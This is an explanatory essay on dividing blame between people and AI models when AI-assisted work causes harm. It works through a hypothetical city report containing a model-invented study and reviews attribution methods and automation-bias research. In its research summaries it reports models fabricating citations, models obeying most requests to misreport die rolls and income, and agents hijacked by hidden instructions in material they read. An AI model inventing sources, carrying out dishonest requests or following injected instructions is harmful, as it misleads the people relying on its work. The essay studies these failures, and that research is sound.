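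Including random codes in both the prompt and the article raises the score because the score is an average of the passages' scores, weighted by each passage's share of the total information. Random codes carry a lot of information because they are almost impossible to guess, and they score high because a prompt that contains them makes them almost certain. Suppose the body of an article contains 300 bits and scores 50%, while the codes contain 100 bits and score 90%. The whole article then scores 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 90% = 60%. A name, a date or a page number would have the same kind of effect, whether or not it mattered to the article.

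The result also depends on which prompt the investigator sees. In one test, the measured human share of articles by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 85% when the evaluator had the full prompt, and 15% when the evaluator had the same prompt without the codes. At work, a vendor may hold the full prompt, including standing instructions, while an employer sees only what the employee typed.

Even the full prompt does not show who wrote it. An employee might paste in a detailed brief that another model produced. Amin and colleagues prove that this limits every method that relies on the transcript alone. If the employee wrote the brief, they contributed some amount c, and if they pasted it, they contributed zero. The transcript is identical in both cases, so the method has to give the same answer. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is c/2, which is wrong by half of c in either case.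 A record of where the brief came from can solve this problem, but a better model cannot.

The same mathematics is more helpful for a single disputed passage. An investigator can calculate how much easier a false citation is to predict with the prompt than without it. If the prompt makes no difference, the citation probably did not come from it. Searching the prompt for the supposed author's name would usually be faster, but the calculation could help when the model has reworded an idea from the prompt.

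### Choosing one draft out of several

Xie and colleagues treat the prompt as the person's only input, although they warn that selecting and editing may also count as creative work. It is possible to calculate the most that selecting could add. Let D be the set of n drafts, K the number of the draft that the person picks, and Y the resulting text before any editing. The information that the choice adds is:

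I(K; Y | D) = H(K | D) − H(K | Y, D) ≤ H(K | D) ≤ log₂ n

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives its standard definition, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), summed over every possible value of X. The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative. The second holds because the entropy of a choice is highest, at log₂ n, when all n options are equally likely.

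Choosing one of four drafts adds at most two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one draft out of four. A predictable choice adds less. Someone who takes the first draft 90% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, adds about 0.63 bits on average. Someone who always takes the first draft adds nothing. Accepting the only draft also adds nothing, unless we count rejecting it as a second option, in which case the choice adds at most one bit.

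Choosing one of four drafts supplies two bits, a tiny share of a text. Amin and colleagues estimate that fluent prose by a model contains about 1.4 bits per token (converted from their unit), so a passage of 1,000 tokens contains about 1,400 bits, and the choice supplies roughly 0.14% of them. Jason Allen said he had entered 624 prompts for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. Choosing one image out of 624 would add at most 9.3 bits, although the prompts themselves added more.

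Bits measure how many possibilities a choice rules out, not how much depends on the choice. A jury's choice between "guilty" and "not guilty" decides the trial, but it adds at most one bit to a transcript that may fill thousands of pages.

Choosing among drafts can also make a rare output likely. Suppose that one in twenty of a model's drafts seriously overstates the evidence. Someone who asks for 64 independent drafts, and picks one that overstates the evidence if there is one, raises the chance of an overstated report from 5% to about 96%. That choice adds at most six bits of information, and an edit count would show no human changes because the model wrote every word. A causal test, which compares the result with what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, is much better at detecting this influence.

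### CoTrace: who introduced each requirement

Kim and colleagues built CoTrace, the method behind their estimates of who shapes the goals and who does the execution, to follow the decisions that lead to a text. It needs the whole conversation, and language models do the analysis in four steps:

1. **Outcomes and actions.** CoTrace identifies what the two sides are trying to produce, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan. It splits each message into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or supplying code, and labels each one as shaping the goal, executing it or neither.
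2. **Requirements.** It breaks each goal down into requirements that someone could check with a yes or no, such as including a rest stop after lunch. It also notes when either side creates, revises or deletes one.
3. **Influence.** It looks for the actions behind each requirement. An action has direct influence if it states or changes the requirement, and indirect influence if it supplies something that leads to the requirement later.
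4. **Scores.** It gives each influence a score and adds up the scores for each side.

For a party p, a role ρ (shaping or executing) and a requirement r, the formula is:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

The sum covers every action a that the party took in that role. An action scores 1 to 3 points for indirect influence and 4 or 5 for direct influence, with 5 for actions in the message where the requirement first appears. Adding the results for all the requirements gives each side's total, which is easy to convert to a percentage.

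Indirect influence is the most original part of the method. Typically, the model supplies a draft, and the user notices that something is missing and asks for it. The user has stated the requirement, but might never have thought of it without the draft. In a sample of 30 user-created requirements, 18 followed this or a similar pattern, with the model supplying a draft, some background or a plan. It is hard to say how much such influence should count. One participant in the later user study thought the model's suggestions of rooftop and summit views were too minor to count at all.

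The models did only 11–26% of the goal-shaping in the 638 logs, but they contributed a larger share of the detailed requirements. Kim and colleagues examined three kinds of task separately and found that chatbots introduced 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. Many of the logs come from older models, such as GPT-4o, so current models may well contribute more.

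Agents that could act without first sending a message introduced far fewer requirements, only 5% of the total in academic writing and 6% in data analysis. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, but the low shares could also result from how CoTrace measures contributions. It counts only requirements that somebody states, so an agent that silently decides to leave out half the data gets no credit for that decision. In simulations, making agents send a message before each action raised their share of the requirements from 25% to 43%. Some of that increase may have come from agents announcing decisions they would otherwise have made silently.

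### Ten people see their own scores

CoTrace can also change how people see their own work. Kim and colleagues asked ten frequent AI users to plan trips, once with a model and once with another person. For the session with the model, participants rated their own contributions and the model's, looked at CoTrace's analysis, and then rated both again.

On a five-point scale, the ten participants lowered their rating of their own contribution to the execution by 1.8 points on average and raised the model's by 0.5. Their ratings of the model's role in shaping the goals changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, so the mean dropped by only 0.4. Nine of the ten said the tool had helped them notice something new about the collaboration.

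This shows that people's first impressions of their contributions are unstable, which fits Zindulka and colleagues' finding that people forget where their ideas came from. The revised ratings were not necessarily more accurate, because the participants had just seen numbers on a screen and, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, may have anchored on them.

One participant complained that, according to CoTrace, they "did nothing", although they had used the model's suggestions as a starting point and chosen among them. The participant said the tool "doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items". CoTrace can recognise a choice that someone turns into a stated requirement, but it gives little weight to the thinking behind that choice.

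### How far to trust the scoring model

Every step of CoTrace relies on a language model's judgment. One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations and accepted 97% of the goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels that CoTrace produced. These figures do not measure how many requirements or influences it missed.

The researchers then added random errors to the scoring model's output. Corrupting 30% of the labels changed the models' overall share of goal-shaping by less than one percentage point. This suggests that random errors have little effect on averages over hundreds of conversations, where they largely cancel out. Errors that consistently favor one side would still skew the averages, and there is some sign of such errors. In six of the nine wrong influence labels, the scoring model credited the wrong party. These included cases where a user gave a broad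 goal and the model worked out the specific requirements, but the scoring model gave the user most of the credit.

The choice of scoring model also matters. GPT-5.2, which did most of the scoring, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant. Llama 3.1 8B traced 77% to it and split the same conversations into 2.7 times as many requirements. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results were much closer to GPT-5.2's, so part of the gap is due to Llama 3.1 8B being a weak model. Still, anyone who wants to use such a score against an employee should run at least two strong models and have a person read the passages where their results differ.

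### CoTrace and the rent-subsidy report

Suppose the model introduced its four drafts by telling the analyst that every main argument needed a published study behind it. CoTrace might then give the analyst 5 points for requiring the report to cover the city's rent subsidies, and the model 5 points for requiring a study behind every main argument. "Make the case stronger" is too vague to check with a yes or no, so it would probably not count as a requirement, but it could earn the analyst 2 points for indirectly influencing the model's requirement.

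The analyst would have 7 of the 12 points, or 58% of the goal-shaping. If the scoring model swapped the 5 and the 2 for the second requirement, giving the analyst most of the credit for it, the analyst's share would rise to 83%. An error that hardly affects the average of 638 conversations can greatly change the result for one short conversation.

Neither figure accounts for the false study. Under CoTrace's instructions, content does not count as a requirement, so no one would earn goal-shaping points for the study. The model would get the same credit for executing the request as if the study had been real. CoTrace also does not weight requirements by importance, so a rule about title length could count as much as a rule about evidence. Two of the four drafts in the case log did not cite the study, but the analyst would get few points, if any, for choosing one that did.

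The scores also leave out what each party knew. An analyst who had read a warning about invented studies the day before would get the same 58% as one who had never heard of the problem. Kim and colleagues say their scores do not measure responsibility, and Ye makes the same point about contribution traces in general.

The manager and whoever left citation checking switched off would have no score, because neither took part in the conversation. If the city disciplined people in proportion to their scores, the manager would face no discipline, whether they had sixty documents to approve that day or only one.

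## Testing whose choice made the harm more likely

The manager in the rent-subsidy case has no CoTrace score but could have stopped the report, so an inquiry must consider the manager's approval. A causal test can cover everyone who had a chance to prevent the harm. For each party, the investigator asks whether the harm would still have happened if that party had done what it should have (its reference conduct). For the manager, this might be looking up the main citations before approving the report.

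The question gets harder when someone else would have done the same thing. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her, but she still broke it. The paper's definition of causation counts her throw as a cause because the bottle would have stayed intact if she had not thrown and Billy had still done nothing, as he actually did. Similarly, an analyst who passes on a false citation helps to cause the error even if a colleague was ready to send the same text.

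Several people can also cause an outcome together. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures a person's degree of responsibility by how many others would have had to act differently before that person's choice became decisive. If that number is n, the degree is 1/(n + 1). When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so each of those voters has degree 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before a given voter's choice became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

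A reviewer's degree of responsibility depends on the approval rules. When three reviewers all approve a report, each has degree 1 if a single rejection would have sent it back, and degree 1/2 if it would have taken two.

### The degree of blameworthiness

Nobody in an office knows for certain what a check will find, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner work with probabilities. They compare the action a that a party took with an alternative a′, and calculate how much more likely the first made a bad outcome φ:

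δ = max(0, Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a′))

Blame also depends on what the alternative would have cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame him for doing nothing. The degree of blameworthiness therefore includes a discount for cost:

db = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and the larger N is, the less that cost reduces blame. If a party had several alternatives, its degree of blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any of them.

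Suppose the manager believes that 5% of reports like this one contain a false citation, and that half an hour of checking would reduce the risk of approving one to 1%. Then δ is 4 percentage points. If we measure cost in hours and set N at 4, the discount factor is 3.5/4, and the degree of blameworthiness is 3.5%. The manager had sixty reports to approve that day. Checking them all would have taken thirty hours, so it was not an available alternative, but the manager might have been able to check the few most important reports or tell the city that the workload was impossible.

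A degree of 3.5% seems very low for someone who ignored a known risk, because the formula measures the added risk before anyone knows the outcome, and harms that are rare to begin with always produce small numbers. A drunk driver raises the chance of killing someone on a particular trip by much less than 3.5 percentage points. The formula also doesn't measure how serious the harm is. It is more useful for comparing the options a party had than for deciding how severely to punish it.

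Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's method has the advantage of calculating blame separately for each outcome. In one of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. If someone pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 20% chance of dying. Someone who doesn't pull the lever is not to blame for the five deaths, but bears some blame for the sixth.

The same reasoning applies to the tenants. Suppose the council had a 70% chance of cutting the programme without the false study and a 90% chance with it. If the analyst had looked the study up, they would almost certainly have kept it out of the report, but this would have reduced the tenants' risk of losing their subsidies by only about 20 percentage points. One could reasonably blame the analyst heavily for misinforming the council and much less for the cuts.

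The probabilities in the formula are the party's own beliefs before acting, but only if those beliefs are reasonable, so ignorance is not automatically an excuse. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) similarly says that what a doctor should have known may matter more than what the doctor actually knew.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intention. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected that outcome. The analyst would presumably have typed "make the case stronger" even if those words had no effect on whether the model invented sources. By this definition, the analyst did not intend the false study, but may still have been careless.

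### Measuring how much the human adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of a system's behaviour comes from the human. Let Y be everything the automated part detects, works out and recommends, and let Z be the action that follows. The human share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is again entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know what the machine did, and the model attributes this remainder to the human. A share of 0 means that the machine's output determines the action, and a share of 1 means that the action does not depend on the machine.

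For example, suppose a model recommends approving half of all reports and rejecting the rest, and a manager follows nine in ten recommendations of each kind. H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Z | Y) is about 0.47 bits, so the human share is 47%. If the manager follows 99 in 100, the human share falls to 8%.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system that picks out possible targets and leaves the decision to a human operator. They found that the human share is often low even when the human has major functions, and concluded that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading. This is a good reason not to assume that people have much influence just because their approval is required.

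The measure is much less useful for blaming the approver. A manager who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets a share of 100%, while one who approves everything gets no score because both entropies are zero. A low share doesn't show whether the manager had no chance to disagree or never bothered to. The calculation also assumes that people and machines behave consistently over time, but a manager who gets tired or learns from mistakes will not.

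Entropy also describes a pattern of decisions, so it cannot apply to a single one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two other measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person's own observations. The other rates how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew.

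In their example, an alert system reports a signal, but the person's observation strongly suggests a false alarm. The system's report alone would imply a 72% chance that the signal is real, and the person's observation alone would imply 1%. Combining them correctly gives 8%. The person dismisses the alert, and the signal turns out to be real. By these measures, the person supplied 79% of the information and made an entirely reasonable decision. Someone can therefore have most of the influence over a bad outcome without doing anything wrong.

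### Errors the human would have made anyway

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) compare a human working with an AI to the same human working alone. They call an error inevitable if the human would also have made it alone, and avoidable otherwise. They divide inevitable errors into flagged ones, where the AI asked the human to decide, and unflagged ones, where the AI decided by itself.

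They tried this on a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. A weak image-recognition model made the diagnosis when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to a "doctor", which was really a stronger model. The system made 158 errors:

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, unflagged | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
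| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The human who decided |

The rule for avoidable errors is sensible, but the rule for unflagged inevitable errors makes less sense, because asking the doctor would not have changed the diagnosis. Qi and colleagues defend it by saying that an AI should always consider whether human help might reduce the risk. That is a reasonable standard, and an AI that breaks it may deserve blame for doing so, but not for these 83 errors, which the breach did not cause.

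Under the formal definition, an error is "inevitable" if this particular human would have made it alone. A careless doctor who misses an obvious pneumonia with or without the AI therefore makes an inevitable error and still deserves blame. But the rule that humans answer for flagged inevitable errors is unfair if no human could have made the right diagnosis. It would turn the doctor into a moral crumple zone, and a designer could escape responsibility by flagging every hard case. The investigator therefore also needs to compare the doctor with a competent one who had the same image and the same amount of time. If the competent doctor would also have failed, the real one may owe the patient an explanation but is not to blame.

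The scheme also handles automation bias badly. Suppose the AI flags an X-ray and suggests the wrong diagnosis, and a doctor who would have diagnosed it correctly alone accepts the suggestion. The error is avoidable, so under the rules the AI and the people who designed the flagging system are to blame, even though the flagging worked. It would make more sense to ask why the doctor accepted the suggestion and how the AI presented it.

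### Dividing the blame between a model and a reviewer

Often both the model and the reviewer fall short. Suppose a model makes a harmful error in 20% of its outputs, when a well-chosen and properly configured model would do so in 2%. A reviewer then misses 90% of the errors, when a reasonable reviewer would miss 30%. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an output causes harm:

| Model's errors | Reviewer's misses | Chance of harm |
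|---|---|---|
| 2% (reference) | 30% (reference) | 0.6% |
| 20% (actual) | 30% (reference) | 6% |
| 2% (reference) | 90% (actual) | 1.8% |
| 20% (actual) | 90% (actual) | 18% |

Together, the two failures raise the chance of harm by 17.4 percentage points. How much of that increase we attribute to each failure depends on which one we add first. If we start with the bad model, it adds 5.4 points and the bad review then adds 12. If we start with the bad review, it adds 1.2 points and the bad model then adds 16.2.

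The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging each contribution over every possible order. The model's average is 10.8 points and the reviewer's is 6.6, so the shares are about 62% and 38%. The model's 62% would have to go to the developer, the deployer or whoever chose the model.

Now suppose that the reviewer had so little time that even a conscientious person would have missed 70% of the errors. Nothing that anyone actually did has changed, but the shares become about 87% and 13%. Changing the model's reference can reverse the result:

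| Reference for the model | Reference for the reviewer | Model's share | Reviewer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% errors | 30% missed | 62% | 38% |
| 2% errors | 70% missed | 87% | 13% |
| 15% errors | 30% missed | 22% | 78% |

The split therefore depends on the reference conduct. An expert who testifies that a reviewer was "38% responsible" has already decided what a reasonable reviewer and a reasonable model would have done, and the other side should ask how the expert decided that. Measured catch rates can help set a realistic reference for the reviewer, but they only show how reviewers perform, and a whole profession can perform worse than it should.

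The shares also depend on which parties are counted. Suppose a careful reviewer would miss 30% of the errors with a normal workload and 70% with the workload the city imposed, while a careless one would miss 90% either way. If we treat the workload as a third contributor, the reviewer's share is 22%, the city's is 9%, and the model's rises from 62% to 69%, even though the model performs the same as before.

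In 2019, Friedenberg and Halpern used the Shapley value to divide blame. Qi and colleagues object that this method can give agents more blame simply because they contribute more to the task. The objection is fair when the method divides the work itself, but not when each party's share depends on how far its conduct fell below the reference. A model that wrote the entire report but made errors only at the reference rate would get no blame.

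### Running the prompt again

Human conduct is hard to repeat under the same conditions, but an investigator who still has access to the model can run it hundreds of times. This helps separate the effect of the user's steering from the model's own tendency to make a mistake.

Suppose the model invents a source in 30 of 200 runs (15%) when given the analyst's original prompt. With a neutral prompt, which asks for the same report without "make the case stronger", it invents one in 6 of 200 runs (3%). The wording accounts for 12 of the 15 percentage points, or four fifths of the risk. The remaining fifth is present even with the neutral prompt.

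This result is less precise than it sounds because of chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for the wording's share runs from about 53% to 91%. If the investigator had run each prompt only 20 times, the same rates would have produced about three invented sources with one prompt and one or none with the other, a difference that could easily be a coincidence.

The test also cannot show whether this particular invented study was one of the four in five that the wording produced. It shows only that the study probably was, assuming that the wording never prevents an invention that the neutral prompt would have caused. This might be enough in a civil case, where a claimant usually needs to show that something is more likely than not, but it would not be enough in a criminal case.

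A different comparison prompt could change the answer. If the investigator added "cite only sources you have opened" and the model then invented a source in 1 of 200 runs, the analyst's choice of prompt would account for nearly all the risk. But it may be unreasonable to expect an analyst to think of that instruction. And even if the wording accounts for four fifths of the risk, the analyst doesn't automatically deserve four fifths of the blame. People often ask for stronger arguments, and a developer should make sure its model can respond without inventing evidence.

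An investigator may also be unable to re-run the model under the original conditions. The developer may have retired that version, or the vendor may have changed the model's standing instructions. If the model searched the web, the pages may have changed since. Testing a newer version may reveal little about how the one the analyst used behaves.

Even a saved copy can be misleading. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and restored each one several times, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies always matched each other, but they diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence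 of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. After the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original run.

The divergences never changed the final result in this experiment, and nobody has measured how much they would affect a language model. But re-runs can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing them with the original run and reporting how often they match. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers, in which case the investigator has to compare how often something happens over many runs, as in the test with 200.

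The cleanest tests change only one thing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Because the words were identical, the difference must have come from the apparent source. A model may therefore be more likely to repeat its own mistake than to accept the same mistake from a user.

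### Finding the decisive step in an agent's log

When one or more agents take dozens of steps, the investigator also has to decide which step to test. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a failure has several, they blame the earliest. Three experts used this definition to label failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

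Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the errors by reading the logs. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest one after which failure was inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a study at step 3, a second misses the invention when checking the draft at step 9, and a third sends the report to the council at step 12. If the third agent could still have held the report back, the decisive step is step 3 under Zhang and colleagues' definition and step 12 under the other. In the rent-subsidy case, one definition would likewise point to the model and the other to the manager.

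Experts disagree even when they have the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced engineers to mark the mistaken steps in 289 logs and describe what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, one analyst expected the agents to start with a web search and another thought starting with code was fine, so they blamed different steps. These disagreements are about what the agents should have done, so a more detailed log would not settle them.

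Someone reading a log can also easily mistake something that merely happened at the same time for a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at a set of tests in which attackers hid harmful instructions in material that agents would read. Responses from online services carried the attack in 84.6% of the test tasks and in 84.9% of the successful attacks, so their large share of the successes doesn't show that they were the weak point. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers could not tell whether service responses were any more dangerous than local files.

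Newer methods change a step and run the agent again. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several small corrections to a step and re-runs everything after that step. If any correction leads to success, the step counts as a cause of the failure. This is better than only reading the agent's log, but agents behave partly at random, so with enough attempts one may succeed by luck.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a placebo to separate the effect of correcting an agent's action from the effect of rerunning the agent. They restore a simulated online shop to its state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a corrected one, and let the agent continue, repeating this five times. For the placebo, they do the same with the original action. They then subtract the placebo's success rate from the correction's. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the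 correction and one of five after the placebo, the estimated effect of the correction is 60 percentage points.

On 62 failures, the best of 13 models found corrections that raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 points, but the models' results were too close to rank reliably. For five of the failures, no model found a correction that worked. Forcing a strong model to change the last step made its result 17.1 points worse. This matters because, according to a study that Canale and Soulis cite, always naming the last step would be right 67–96% of the time on older benchmarks. Investigators may also be tempted to blame the last step because the harm usually becomes visible there.

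A successful correction shows where someone could have prevented the failure, which is not necessarily where the failure began. Whoever makes the correction also already knows that the run failed. Canale and Soulis gave five models the harder task of watching a run as it happened and intervening at most once, without knowing whether it would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the worst at preventing them. Similarly, an investigator who knows that a report contains a false study and finds it in two minutes should not conclude that the manager could have found it just as easily.

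The most reliable labels come from errors that researchers introduce themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but real failures often have several causes.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit between interacting steps. In an artificial test where two steps jointly caused the outcome and a third had no effect, the method gave the first two 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about 0. The method has not yet been shown to work on real failures, and it would have the same problem as the reviewer example, because someone still has to choose what each step should have been.

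### Vague goals and dishonest results

A re-run can show how a prompt affects a model, but the design of a tool also affects what people ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in a series of experiments published in *Nature*. In the first, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers randomly assigned them one of three ways to instruct it:

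| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who delegated were very similar. Köbis and colleagues think the dial and the examples made cheating easier because people could get the program to cheat without telling it exactly how.

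The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main results also held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. Because the researchers assigned participants at random, the results are unlikely to be due to dishonest people preferring the dial.

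Written instructions had a weaker effect. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25% described their instructions as asking for some cheating, which is close to the result for explicit rules. They asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human. A prompt like "make the case stronger" is vague like the dial but written in words, so these experiments do not show whether it is more like the dial or the written instructions.

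AI models obeyed requests to cheat as much as possible far more often than human agents did. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, the models obeyed roughly 60%. Human agents obeyed only about 25–40% across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. A human assistant might therefore have stopped some of the dishonesty that a model carried out. This is a good reason to treat the model as more than a passive tool when tracing what caused the harm.

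Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop three of the four models from cheating in the die-roll task. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited misreporting the rolls, and it worked best when placed at the end of the user's message. These models are now old, and the stakes were a few cents, so the exact rates may not apply to current models used in an office.

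The most useful result for the rent-subsidy case is that the interface can matter as much as the person using it. If the city's writing tool had a slider marked "more persuasive", the vendor's design could have contributed to the harm even if the analyst moved the slider. The vendor could test this by giving some users the slider and others a plain text box, then comparing how often their reports overstate the evidence.

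## How often people catch a model's errors

A reviewer's share of the blame depends on how many errors a reasonable reviewer would have missed. Researchers have measured how many errors people miss, usually by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they correct it. In recent experiments, the catch rate, which is the share of a model's errors that a reviewer finds, ranges from about 20% to about 80%. An average would therefore mean little, and an investigator has to ask which experiment most resembles the review being investigated.

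### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, as when a manager accepts an invented study because the model presented it as real. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a manager believes that the writing tool checks citations and takes the lack of a warning to mean they are fine.

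Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that it occurs because people who trust a system spend their limited attention on other tasks, so they check the underlying information less often or look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it.

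*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes ten British breast-screening readers who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

A 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues tested errors of commission by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study shows that experts are vulnerable to wrong advice, but not how often it misleads them in a clinic, where AI systems make far fewer mistakes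 and readings have consequences.

People may defer to machines much as they defer to each other. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how people use a chatbot to solve short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could consult the chatbot as much as they liked or ignore it.

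In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the answers right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

That last figure, 80%, is too high as a measure of the chatbot's harm, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. Those without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. It was 14.3 points over all the questions on which the chatbot was wrong, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of these. If the chatbot had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points, where people did consult it, which is still a serious loss.

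Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator, where a person hands over one task but stays in charge of the reasoning. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because it is a general dependence on the machine's judgment, not just a tendency to make particular errors.

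The distinction is reasonable, but accuracy scores cannot establish it. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle, got 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would look the same in the data as someone who never thought about it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about the research, points out that deferring to the AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

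Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. So even a reviewer's sincere confidence in a report is poor evidence that they checked it.

### Saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who cannot tell whether a claim is true should say so and ask for evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 participants on whether AI advice discourages people from saying they don't know. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the model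 was unlikely to get right, so its advice was almost always wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. People with AI also got fewer questions right. In the next experiment, when no money was at stake, 28% of responses were correct without AI and 10% with it, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

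The advice affected people even when they had not asked for it. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Office software that offers unrequested drafts could have a similar effect.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who relied on the advice cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know the advice was wrong, and people have some reason to use a specific answer from a source that is often helpful. The result is still worrying for anyone who depends on human review, because a manager who would ask for evidence for a bare claim may not ask when the claim comes with a citation, even if the cited study is invented.

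### Two reliance rates

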